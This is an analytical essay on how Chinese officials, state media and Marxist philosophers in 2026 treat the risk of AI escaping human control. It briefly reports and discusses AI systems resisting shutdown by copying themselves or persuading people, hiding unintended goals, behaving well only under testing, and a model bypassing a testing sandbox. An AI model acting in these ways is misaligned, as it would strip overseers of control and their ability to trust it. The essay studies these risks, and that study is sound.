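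Comparisons of the models themselves show a smaller gap, though its size depends on the test. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The article, published in Global Times, a tabloid that belongs to *People's Daily*, also quotes JPMorgan analysts who thought that recent Chinese models were close to the frontier but that the United States still led.

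Qi noted that leading models from the two countries had traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. Global Times has an interest in making the gap look small, but JPMorgan reached a similar judgement. China seems to be behind, but close enough that its leaders can reasonably hope to catch up.

A gap this small may make them less willing to pause than a large one would, because a country close to the front would give up a chance to lead, while one far behind would lose little. Yu writes that AI is moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution", and that Chinese firms can often catch up or overtake within one or two generations of models because new generations now follow each other so quickly. By "self-evolution" he seems to mean mainly quicker releases. Still, he presents faster and more autonomous improvement as an opportunity for China, while researchers who worry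 about an intelligence explosion regard it as the danger.

China's success does not end the old fear either. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), a China Daily article republished by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes a growing perception that China is "no longer merely catching up". If that perception spreads, officials will have less reason to describe China as backward, but they can still describe other countries as trying to hold it down, as they did repeatedly in September 2026.

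### "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"

One saying in Chinese debates about AI policy is *bu fazhan shi zui da de bu anquan*, "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a speaker can use the saying to compare the danger of an AI system harming people with the danger of a foreign rival overtaking China, and rank the second as worse.

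The reasoning starts from the maxim that the backward get beaten. A country's security depends on its strength relative to other countries, and that strength depends on technology. If China slows down while others continue, it becomes relatively weaker and is exposed to the foreign domination that the Party exists to prevent. In these terms, a pause proposed as a precaution is itself the risk and needs its own justification.

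On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that he called for much stronger AI security. Chen was describing a current version of the steamship problem, in which a rival has a weapon that China cannot yet match. If he is right about those models, pausing AI development would leave China less able to defend itself.

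The aim of catching up with the West is a much stronger argument against a pause by China alone than against one that every leading country observes and can check, because in a joint pause nobody falls behind. A Chinese official could accept the argument and still favour a joint slowdown if he trusted the verification.

The word "greatest" is also a problem. China lost wars, territory and millions of lives during its century of humiliation, but it recovered, and no country would recover from human extinction. A defender of the saying therefore has to hold that extinction from AI is so unlikely that the familiar danger still outweighs it. Many officials may think this, and they can point out that foreign powers have invaded China several times while no machine has ever wiped out a species. But the history of the Opium Wars doesn't help establish how likely AI is to cause extinction.

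In practice the government has not treated every delay as a threat. According to CNA, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules on generative AI, then released many of the chatbots once the rules took effect that August. Delaying public products is a much smaller sacrifice than halting frontier research, but the regulator did so while Chinese firms were racing to answer ChatGPT.

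### The reaction of September 2026

The best test so far of how this aim shapes the official view came on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Two Anthropic researchers had recently warned that AI could lead to human extinction, so the proposal reached China together with the strongest form of the concern about losing control of AI.

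It also came with proposed measures against China. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip exports, better protection of American models against theft, and action against *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's answers. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. He acknowledged in the same essay that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation.

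Chinese state media answered within two days. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, called the three executives' agreement a "coordinated play". In the longer passage that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily said the agreement was meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy in Washington and keep investors enthusiastic. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance.

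Someone who saw only those three phrases might conclude that Beijing had dismissed the danger. The fuller texts deny something narrower.

| Statement | Rejected | Left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Global Times editorial, 13 September | That the essay is really about safety | Excluding China raises the risk of losing control of AI |
| China Daily editorial, 14 September | That the executives are acting for humanity | China and the United States should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone |
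| Foreign ministry, 14 September | That a Chinese lead would be a danger | Global governance of AI is worth having |
| *People's Daily* commentary, 16 September | That AI belongs to the great powers | The two countries should manage risk together |
| Global Times investigation, 18 September | That the proposed slowdown is altruistic | "Legitimate safety concerns" require global discussion |

"Fearmongering" is the easiest of the phrases to misread. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Guo used it when answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. He was objecting to fear of China, and his reply did not address whether AI could escape human control. Other reports presented the remark as a response to the slowdown proposal in general, but the question he was asked is better evidence of what he meant.

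The Global Times editorial used the risk itself as an argument, claiming that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). To make that argument, the newspaper must have expected readers to accept that loss of control was possible. On the same day that China Daily attacked the executives, a Chinese standards body released a new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that the new version warns about "recursive self-improvement", the dynamic that Amodei had given as a reason for caution.

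Critics who question companies' motives for warning about AI sometimes question the risk too. Li Yong, a trade researcher whom Qi interviewed, described talk of runaway AI as a story that companies tell to protect their interests. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology firms had reasons to make AI seem more dangerous than it was. His remark casts doubt on the risk itself, at least in the short term, though he also warned that long-term risks should be taken seriously. Both men were speaking for themselves.

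The charge that Amodei wanted to hold China back needs little proof, since he had written as much. The evidence for a commercial motive is more circumstantial. Global Times pointed out that the essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise 100 billion dollars on the stock market, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. A company might do both and still sincerely want everyone to slow down, including itself. Even if Chinese writers established a self-serving motive, the warning could still be true, and they would have to address it.

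Some Chinese scholars already question American motives while supporting cooperation on AI safety. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, told Global Times that Amodei was trying to protect his company from Chinese competitors. Ten days earlier, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, had cited the growing number of incidents with frontier systems and argued for practical cooperation with the United States.

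None of these statements ranks very high on the scale of authority that applies to Chinese texts. The most authoritative is probably the *People's Daily* commentary published under the name "Zhong Sheng". The Straits Times' *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026) shows that the commentary's writers were mostly concerned with the American complaints about distillation. They offered "constructive and professional" talks on AI but did not take up Amodei's idea of pacing. The collective leadership published no answer to that idea.

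State media were also selective about whose AI was dangerous. In October, *AI needs guardrails, not gatekeepers*, a guest essay in Global Times, repeated an OpenAI researcher's view that human extinction looked very likely without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The essay used this view to accuse American firms of recklessness and praised China's rules by contrast. *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026), a China Daily column, made a similar case and listed incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It listed no Chinese model, although researchers had reported in August that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a British government testing sandbox. Given the fear of falling behind, this selection is convenient, because danger from American laboratories is one more reason for China to have strong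 AI of its own.

### The same refusal in Washington

American leaders, who have no Marxist doctrine to defend, rejected a slowdown just as firmly. Four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would lose the country its edge over China. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown within two days of the essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

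Bessent reasons much like Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, who told Qi that no company would really slow down because each wanted only the others to do so. Both men expect their rivals to continue, and neither needs a theory of history to think so. China's refusal to slow down is therefore poor evidence that Marxism prevents its leaders from taking existential risk seriously, since rivalry alone would lead to the same refusal.

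Trump came closer than the Chinese foreign ministry to denying the danger. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns about AI, while Guo complained about confrontation and did not mention the technology's risks in his answer.

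## Can Party philosophy accept that a machine might escape its makers?

In September 2026 Chinese officials and editors argued mainly about Anthropic's motives, which didn't require them to decide whether a machine can escape human control. Some of China's Marxist philosophers have tried to answer that question. Wang Weiguang, one of the most senior, headed the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state's main research body for those fields, until 2018. He spoke about AI at two conferences in April and July 2026, and the journal *Marxist Philosophy* published an essay based on the talks. Cowhig (2026) translated the essay into English in *2026: Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*.

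The essay is a signed article, so it does not commit the Party to its views. It is useful because Wang Weiguang starts from premises that most Party theorists would accept and concludes firmly that people will control AI. If the premises don't support that conclusion, theorists who share them need a different argument for it.

### Wang Weiguang's argument

In the essay's abstract he reasons as follows:

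1. Human thought reflects social life and grows out of social and historical practice.
2. Thought therefore has features that AI lacks: a social character, a basis in practice, a history, a culture that people hand down, and awareness of itself as a subject.
3. AI is a product of human labour and ingenuity.
4. AI can greatly surpass human thought and will replace it in more and more activities.
5. AI will hardly ever replace thought completely, because thought keeps developing and the brain keeps evolving.
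6. The social system in which people invent, develop and use AI constrains it.
7. Humanity was able to create AI and "will surely also be capable of controlling it".

In the fourth step, Wang Weiguang does not expect machines to stay inferior to humans, unlike many others who stress the difference between the two. This is a large concession, because he then has to show in the other steps why AI that outperforms people at so much would still obey them.

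### Does it matter whether AI really thinks?

The first two steps are standard Marxism, in which *practice* means what people do together to change the world, above all work. Mao wrote in 1963 that correct ideas come only from social practice. On this view, a language model has only second-hand knowledge, taken from what people wrote down.

The difference may shrink as AI systems begin to act and learn from the results. Li Dehao, who runs a research institute for digital industry in Guangdong, described that change in *When Machines Begin to Think, How Should Humans Live with Them?* (2026), an interview in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*. He said that AI was gaining hands and feet that let it act in the physical world, and that this changed the nature of the risk.

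Even if the difference is permanent, it has little bearing on control, which depends on what a system can do and how it behaves when people try to stop it. In 1988 an American graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. The program had no culture, history or self-awareness, but it spread much faster than he had intended, and his attempt to send out instructions for stopping it came too late.

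An AI without consciousness could still resist human control. The philosopher Zhou Guoping, in a *Qiushi* essay of November 2026, holds that our basic attitude to AI depends on whether it has, or could have, consciousness. He leans towards the view that consciousness needs a biological body, and he concludes that AI is a machine and not a new species, since people supply its data, computing power and algorithms. This is a reasonable answer to stories in which robots come to resent their masters, but a system that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off if it can work out that this would prevent the goal. Li noted that some businesses already give AI long-running goals, such as operating on its own and continuing to earn money.

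Zhou Guoping also finds no sign that AI has a conscience or sympathy, and infers that people must take responsibility for how it develops. The same premise supports a more worrying conclusion, that a very capable system without a conscience would have no scruples to restrain it if outside controls failed.

Marxist theorists also have an economic reason to insist that AI is a tool. In Marx's economics, only human labour creates new value, while a machine passes on the value that went into making it. His account of exploitation depends on that distinction. *A Critique of Misinterpretations of Marx's Labor Theory of Value* (2026) defends the theory against the claim that machines now create value, arguing that AI is still an instrument of production. A theorist who accepted AI as an agent in its own right might have to reconsider Marx's economics as well.

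The fifth step, that AI will never completely replace human thought, is about what people will have left to do. An AI system could leave poetry and friendship to humans and still be impossible to stop. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, gave a popular version of the same reassurance in June 2026, as World Journal reported in *中美科技追平？*. He pointed out that dogs have a far better sense of smell than people and that nobody has ever felt harmed by it. But people are in charge of dogs because they plan better, and planning is one of the abilities in which AI might surpass people.

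The evolution of the brain also does little to support Wang Weiguang's case. In *Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Era* (2025), Wang Xingfu, a Marxist philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, observes that the human brain has hardly changed in more than ten thousand years, while AI improves with each new model. He concludes that humans would be bound to lose a contest of intelligence.

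### Does making a thing mean mastering it?

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, probably provides the best Marxist support for the final step. In *Ludwig Feuerbach* (1886), he argued that people prove they understand a natural process by producing it themselves. His example was alizarin, a red dye that came from the roots of the madder plant until chemists learned to make it from coal tar. If making something proves that you understand it, and understanding it lets you control it, then whoever can make AI can control it.

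AI engineers pass Engels's test only in part. Chemists who make alizarin know its structure and can predict how it will behave, but engineers choose the data and a training procedure, which then sets billions of numbers whose combined workings nobody can fully explain. Wang Xingfu cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that people invented AI but still do not really understand how its intelligence arises.

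Marx and Engels thought that people could lose control of what they make. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), they compared capitalist society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has summoned.

Wang Weiguang may mean only that humanity will eventually learn to control AI, as engineers learned to make steam boilers safe after many had exploded. That claim is more plausible, but it assumes that people would survive the early failures, as most did with boilers.

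### AI as a social power

Liu Fangxi, a researcher at CASS, offers a better defence, which does not depend on comparing minds. In *Automatic Social Mechanical Brain* (2025), he starts from Marx's idea of a "social brain". A person's brain generates thoughts by itself, while writing stores the knowledge of a whole society but can't produce new ideas. Liu argues that a computer both stores social knowledge and automatically generates results from it, and that these results are still human intelligence in social form. He calls it an idealist mistake to regard this social power as non-human, which is a serious criticism among Marxists, who hold that ideas grow out of material life.

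The argument is useful against people who talk about AI as if it came from outside human society, because it draws attention to who built a system, whose knowledge went into it and who profits. It also fits Wang Weiguang's sixth step. If AI is a social power, society should be able to decide what becomes of it.

Liu Fangxi's classification of AI as human intelligence does not settle whether it could escape human control. Marx spent much of his life describing social powers that nobody controlled. A stock market crash consists of human decisions, but the people making them usually can't stop it.

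### What Marx feared from machines

Marx's early name for this problem was *alienation*. When a carpenter makes a table, his skill takes the form of an object. Marx calls this objectification and regards it as a normal part of work. Alienation occurs when the product turns against its maker. In the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx wrote that under capitalism the product confronts the worker "as a power independent of the producer", because it belongs to someone else and adds to that person's power over him. *审思与扬弃* (2026), a paper on AI and human powers, uses the distinction between objectification and alienation to mark the boundary between AI and human abilities.

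Marx and Engels broadened the idea in *The German Ideology* (1845–46). They wrote that what people produce together can become "an objective power above us, growing out of our control". They added that at a certain stage the productive forces become "no longer productive but destructive forces", and gave machinery and money as examples. This passage matters more than any other for the question of danger, because Chinese theorists justify AI by calling it a productive force, and Marx and Engels accepted that a productive force can do more harm than good.

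In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx imagined production by an automatic system of machines that embodied society's accumulated knowledge, the "general intellect". People would step aside from the work and act as its "watchman and regulator". This role is close to what AI developers now call human oversight. Marx assumed that the watchman could regulate the machines. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he was gloomier about the factories of his time, where the worker no longer used a tool and "the machine makes use of him".

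In these passages, the factory machine dominates the worker because an owner has set its pace, and the owner can stop it. None of them describes a machine that no one can control. Still, the passages give a Chinese Marxist a respectable vocabulary for asking whether a machine might escape its makers. In an article on Marx's "machine system" and human–machine relations, Wang Yaqi (2026), who teaches at a medical university's school of Marxism, draws on Marx's analysis to ask whether AI could surpass human intelligence and turn against it, and how far it might threaten human survival. Wang argues for guarding against the risks while building a closer partnership between people and machines.

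### Would socialism remove the danger?

Most Chinese Marxists reply that these warnings apply to capitalism, and Marx gives them good grounds. In *The German Ideology*, productive forces turn destructive "under the existing relationships", meaning those of private property. In *Capital*, he observed that workers who had smashed machines needed time to learn that their enemy was the way capital used the machines.

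Several other Chinese scholars apply that lesson to AI much as Lan does:

- Yuan Wei (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, traces both the benefits and the risks of AI to how people use it, which depends in the end on the mode of production.
- Liu Haijun (2021), in *The Civilising Role of AI and the Paradox of Its Development*, argues that private ownership turns AI's gains into unemployment, inequality and enslavement by things, and that only public ownership offers a way out.
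- Wang Shuixing (2022), in *AI and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence*, considers the "end of humanity" contrary to fact. He expects AI to end wage labour and the capitalist class instead.

They have a point about accidents as well as misuse. An engineer's employer decides how much testing to pay for and whether to release a system that failed some tests. A company that fears its competitors may cut corners. A society that ended such competition could remove that cause of accidents, but other causes would remain.

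| How people might lose control | Would public ownership help? |
|---|---|
| Companies skip tests to get ahead of competitors | Yes, if it really ended the competition |
| Owners ignore harm to everyone else | Probably, if the public could hold managers to account |
| Training produces goals that nobody intended | No, except by paying for more research |
| A system behaves well only while people are testing it | No, for the same reason |
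| A system built in another country escapes | No |

The third and fourth rows describe technical failures, and changing who owns an AI system would not help an engineer detect a hidden goal in it. The Chernobyl reactor belonged to a socialist state when it exploded in 1986, and the design of its control rods contributed to the accident. The last row should worry even a theorist who blames capitalism for all the danger, since the American companies he distrusts are building some of the most powerful systems in the world.

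China does not fully meet the condition in the first row either. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with one another, which the theory of the primary stage of socialism permits. Taken literally, Liu Haijun's argument implies that some of the dangers of capitalist AI should exist in China now.

Party theorists might answer that the Party supplies what public ownership does not. In *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a front-page essay in *Study Times*, Zhang (2026) connects AI with changes in the productive forces and relations of production. Introvigne, an Italian sociologist who is very critical of the essay, reports that Zhang treats AI as a new form of "general intellect" and trusts Marxism to keep it to the "correct value orientation". But after the right values are chosen, developers still have to make the AI system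 hold them, and Marxist philosophy has no method for that.

Claiming that socialism produces its own alienation is also politically awkward. In March 1983 Zhou Yang, a veteran cultural official, said in a speech for the centenary of Marx's death that alienation existed in socialist society, including in politics, where officials could turn from servants of the people into masters. Deng Xiaoping criticised such talk that October, at the start of a campaign against "spiritual pollution". Zhou had to criticise himself publicly, and Wang Ruoshui, who had helped write the speech, lost his post as a deputy editor of *People's Daily*.

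Since the 1983 campaign, it has been safe for scholars to blame capitalism for alienated technology, but risky to say that a socialist country could also build something that turns against its makers, because the Party once punished people for applying that idea to the Party itself. Still, an AI system that disobeys its operators is very different from an official who abuses his power, and nothing suggests that today's writers on AI have the campaign in mind.

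### Philosophers who reject the tool model

Several Chinese philosophers avoid the problem by starting from what the machine can do rather than who owns it. In *Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Han Shuifa of Peking University warned that a superintelligence that surpassed people in every respect could dominate, enslave or even eliminate them. He remained hopeful because he thought humans would deliberately advance their own evolution. His answer makes Wang Weiguang's remark about the evolving brain somewhat more concrete, but it requires altering human beings so that they can keep up.

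In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun challenge the claim that thought and AI differ in essence. They defend the view that a state is conscious because of the function it performs, so something other than a biological brain could in theory be conscious. They expect risks from a society with more than one kind of intelligent being, but argue from evolution and game theory that harmonious coexistence is possible.

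The most sustained attack on the tool model comes from Yang Qingfeng, also of Fudan. Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, appeared in *Social Sciences in China*, a leading journal published under CASS, the academy that Wang Weiguang used to run. Yang's target is the assumption that today's AI will develop smoothly into general AI and then superintelligence, as an ever better tool. He thinks the development will break in three places:

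- The technological break comes when AI changes from a tool into an agent.
- The philosophical break comes when AI acquires knowledge from experience that no human body could have.
- The ontological break comes when people have to live beside a new kind of being, which could end their existence.

Yang rightly notes that the statement that humans lead and AI assists is partly a demand, although it sounds like a description. People *should* lead, but they may not. The same applies to *Let Technology Always Remain a Tool of People*, a July 2026 *Qiushi* commentary published under the pen name "Wen Ping". Its title is an instruction, which would hardly be needed if nature guaranteed the result.

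Yang uses the off switch to illustrate the break. Nobody owes a hammer an explanation for throwing it away, but in his thought experiment, a superintelligence that learned of a plan to shut it down might freeze, copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of the plan. His evidence that machines are becoming agents is thin. He relies partly on a robot system from Google's DeepMind that could pick out an object to use as an improvised hammer. This shows flexible reasoning in carrying out a human command, which a very good tool could also do. Yang acknowledges that the mechanism and path to superintelligence are unclear, and he calls his article speculative.

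His remedy is harder to accept than his diagnosis. He hopes that humans and superintelligence can agree on a contract that benefits both, and suggests that people may have no choice but to trust the superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. If the danger is as he describes, trusting it unconditionally means giving up on control.

Yang and his colleagues are more cautious in *Risk Shifts and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), a Fudan report for the World AI Conference that July. They call the tool model short-sighted and harmful because it leads people to overlook the different risks of more powerful AI. They propose a constantly monitored contract between people and machines. When a conflict arose, the system would suspend the matter, and people would discuss it and make the final decision. An "ethicist AI" would help draft the terms.

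One weakness of the proposal is that a contract needs someone who can enforce it. If the superintelligence is much stronger than its human partners, it can ignore the clause that gives them the final decision. If they can make it comply, they already have the control that the contract was supposed to secure.

The report's main term, *cunzailun fengxian* ("ontological risk"), is also easy to misread. It means a change in how people exist, which is much broader than extinction. The report's leading example is Jonathan Gavalas, an American who killed himself after forming an emotional attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot. His father has sued Google. The case raises serious concerns about manipulation and dependence, but it is poor evidence that AI could overpower its makers.

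Even so, the Fudan group had advisers from established institutions, including scholars from CASS and Peking University and an expert from the state institute that drafts electronics standards. The group rejects the tool model but still ties its account of AI ethics to the national goal that usually accompanies that model, which is to make China a strong country in science and technology.

### Survival before progress

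Wang Xingfu goes furthest, because he questions whether people should build such systems at all. His essay came out of a seminar on DeepSeek in February 2025, and much of it praises the company for breaking an American monopoly, but he also warns that AI could destroy or completely enslave humanity. Drawing on Hinton, he fears that an AI system might rewrite its instructions, and he compares AI to a tiger cub whose keepers must make sure it can't kill them when it grows up. He doubts that an AI system more capable than humans in every way would accept their control, even if it let them live.

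Wang Xingfu also thinks socialists should ask for limits on AI, which departs from the usual political argument, made by Liu Haijun, that socialism makes AI safe to develop. Wang contrasts effective accelerationists, who want as few limits on technology as possible, with effective altruists, who have called for a pause in training more powerful models. He describes their dispute as, in a sense, one between capitalism and socialism.

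Wang Xingfu defends this with a different view of history, borrowed from Walter Benjamin, a German Marxist who died in 1940 and who rejected the belief in endless progress along a straight line. In Wang's reading of Benjamin, a true historical materialist is ready to bring time to a stop. He argues that human survival is an absolute requirement and technical achievements have only relative worth, so survival must come first wherever the two conflict. He would rather improve the uses of AI than single-mindedly pursue general AI or superintelligence, and he doubts that general AI is worth pursuing.

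In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development from the Perspective of Science Culture*, Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (2026) reach a milder version of this view without drawing on Benjamin. They argue that not everything science makes possible ought to be done, and they want developers to assess decisions in advance and stop at each stage to reconsider.

In Wang Xingfu's argument, a technical failure that threatened survival would justify a halt no matter who owned the machine. The appeal to socialism does not cover that case. The state's main social science fund supported the project behind his essay, so his argument is not dissident. But it requires him to drop the belief that growing productive forces carry history forward, which Party leaders since Deng have treated as settled. A specialist in foreign Marxism can drop that belief in an academic journal much more easily than an official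 can in a policy document.

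## What have official documents said about loss of control since 2023?

An academic such as Wang Xingfu can put survival ahead of progress because his article commits nobody but himself. Officials have to work with wording that their superiors have approved. Since 2023 they have had much more approved wording about controlling AI to choose from, and it makes three different claims:

- People must keep control of AI.
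- People could lose control of AI.
- Losing control could end humanity.

A government can insist on keeping AI under human control without expecting to lose that control. Arguments abroad about whether Beijing takes AI risk seriously often confuse the two. One side quotes a sentence about human control and the other replies that the leadership doesn't talk about extinction, but these points can both be true.

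Xi Jinping has said that people must keep control of AI. China accepted that people could lose control when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The highest-ranking domestic text to describe such a loss is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding. The most authoritative Chinese text known to connect loss of control with human survival is a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. The Central Committee neither stated that people could lose control of AI nor connected such a loss with human survival in its July 2024 decision or its October 2025 proposals for the five-year plan.

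### The texts in order

Words in quotation marks come from official English versions or from translations. The other entries under "Wording" are paraphrases.

| Date | Text | Issued by | Rank | Wording | Risk named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | Expert committee of the science ministry | Advisory | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | People must keep control |
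| July 2023 | Statement to the UN Security Council | Ambassador Zhang Jun | Diplomat speaking for the state | "runaway wild horse" | People could lose control |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi, for the Chinese state | State initiative with Xi's backing | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | People must keep control |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | Non-binding international statement | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | People could lose control |
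| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Central Committee | Collective leadership | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | AI safety in general |
| Summer 2024 | Commentary on the decision | *People's Daily* | Party press | "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models" | Dangers from advanced models |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Standards committee, under the internet regulator | Non-binding guidance | "attempting to seize control from humans" | People could lose control |
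| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Xi | Speech by the general secretary | "safe, reliable and controllable" | People must keep control |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Chinese government | State document | "safe and controllable" | People must keep control |
| September 2025 | Framework, expanded | As in 2024 | Non-binding guidance | "trusted application, preventing loss of control" | People could lose control |
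| After September 2025 | Interpretation of the framework | Expert, on the regulator's website | Commentary | "AI breaking loose" | Losing control could threaten survival |
| 17 July 2026 | Speech at the World AI Conference | Xi | Speech by the general secretary | "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control" | People must keep control |
| 13 September 2026 | Article on AI security | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Signed article | American models could endanger critical infrastructure | Foreign attack |
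| 14 September 2026 | Framework, new version | Standards body | Non-binding guidance | "recursive self-improvement" | AI that improves itself |
| Mid-November 2026 | Article on an "intelligence explosion" | *Qiushi* | Party's journal of theory | AI could threaten human survival | Losing control could end humanity |

Documents from lower-ranking bodies tend to be more explicit about loss of control. The Central Committee's sentence could apply to almost any technology, while a standards committee describes machines that copy themselves and seek power.

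### "Always under human control", from a committee to Xi

This phrase first appeared low in the hierarchy, almost five years before Xi used it in a speech. An expert committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology included it in one of six ethical norms in September 2021. Sheehan treats it as the first hint that specific concerns about advanced AI were entering policy, though he notes that the norms were nonbinding and came from a single ministry. Xue Lan, the technology policy scholar who chaired the committee, co-signed a scientific paper two years later that named human extinction as a possible result of unchecked AI.

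In the norms themselves, however, the phrase closes a passage mostly about users. It holds that people should be free to refuse an AI service, stop using it at any time, and halt the system. A researcher worried about losing control of AI would also want the right to halt it, but the rest of the passage protects customers from services they don't want.

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The Initiative repeats the phrase in the same sixteen Chinese characters that the committee had used, though the English translations differ slightly. It makes the phrase a duty of developers, who are also supposed to make AI easier to explain and predict. Sheehan rightly concludes that the top leadership had now endorsed the principle, but the endorsement committed the leadership to little because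 the Initiative created no legal duties. The Initiative also criticised countries that form exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI.

"Human control" then took on a military sense in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement concerns only that decision, so both countries could honor it even if an AI system elsewhere ran out of control.

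On 17 July 2026, in his own speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for AI that "always remains under human control", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Before that, he called for a "safety baseline", protection against misuse, and four other measures: laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He had asked for the same four measures at the Politburo session of April 2025, but had ended with a call for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable". He used that older phrase in Shanghai too, so the newer one has not replaced it.

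Xi also spoke in Shanghai of "endogenous and derivative" risks. The 2025 framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its application, and derivative ones that follow from its use in society. Xi's words match the first and third classes, so he seems to have been using the regulators' terms. In *People's Daily* on 1 December 2026, Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, quoted Xi's passage and listed threats to public safety from "system loss of control" among the derivative risks. If Zhang understood Xi correctly, the speech did cover AI systems that escape their operators' control, although Xi did not say so explicitly.

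Specialists interpreted Xi's speech differently. ChinaTalk judged that Xi had raised technical AI safety to the top of the policy agenda. By contrast, a contributor to *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project, pointed out that Western debates emphasise existential risk from superintelligence. These views are compatible, because a leader can give AI safety high priority and still have smaller dangers in mind.

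Party writers also disagreed, or at least emphasised different things. Two days after the speech, a commentator for *Qiushi*'s website explained how to make AI "run steadily", pairing speed with stability and calling speed without stability a gamble. The commentator listed biased algorithms, people trapped in narrow streams of information, and abuse of personal data as risks, but did not mention AI escaping human control. Read alone, the commentary suggests that Xi was talking about consumer protection and fairness.

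The phrase "always under human control" did not appear in the Central Committee's July 2024 decision or its October 2025 proposals. By comparison, "coordinating development and security" took six years to move from Xi's speeches into the Committee's texts. The next Party Congress is due in 2027, and if its report contains "always under human control", the collective leadership will have adopted the phrase.

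### How regulators came to describe a machine that seeks power

Chinese diplomats mentioned loss of control before domestic documents did. In July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, Ambassador Zhang Jun warned against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse". He said people must be able to halt it at critical moments.

Four months later China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, to a British summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there agreed that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might do something its makers did not intend. They also said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

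The declaration accepts more plainly than any other Chinese commitment of comparable standing that control of AI might fail. But a government that signs a joint text accepts wording it might never have chosen. Sheehan adds that the declaration imposed no new requirements and that Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded from international rule-making, which signing let them avoid.

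The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 is the highest-ranking text in the table, but its sentence on AI safety is among the vaguest. A more literal translation than the official one would be "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Sheehan rules out censorship as the meaning because the Party's translators chose "safety" for *anquan* and the decision covers AI-generated content in a different section. The sentence could still refer to many other dangers.

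The official explanations of the decision did little to narrow down the risks. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations". A *People's Daily* commentary was more specific, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for large models that people could control. That August, *The Economist* reported on a study guide for Party officials, which Xi was said to have edited. According to the guide, AI would determine "the fate of all mankind" and must therefore always be controllable. This puts the stakes much higher than the decision does, but it falls short of a warning about extinction, since a technology could also determine humanity's fate by making everyone rich.

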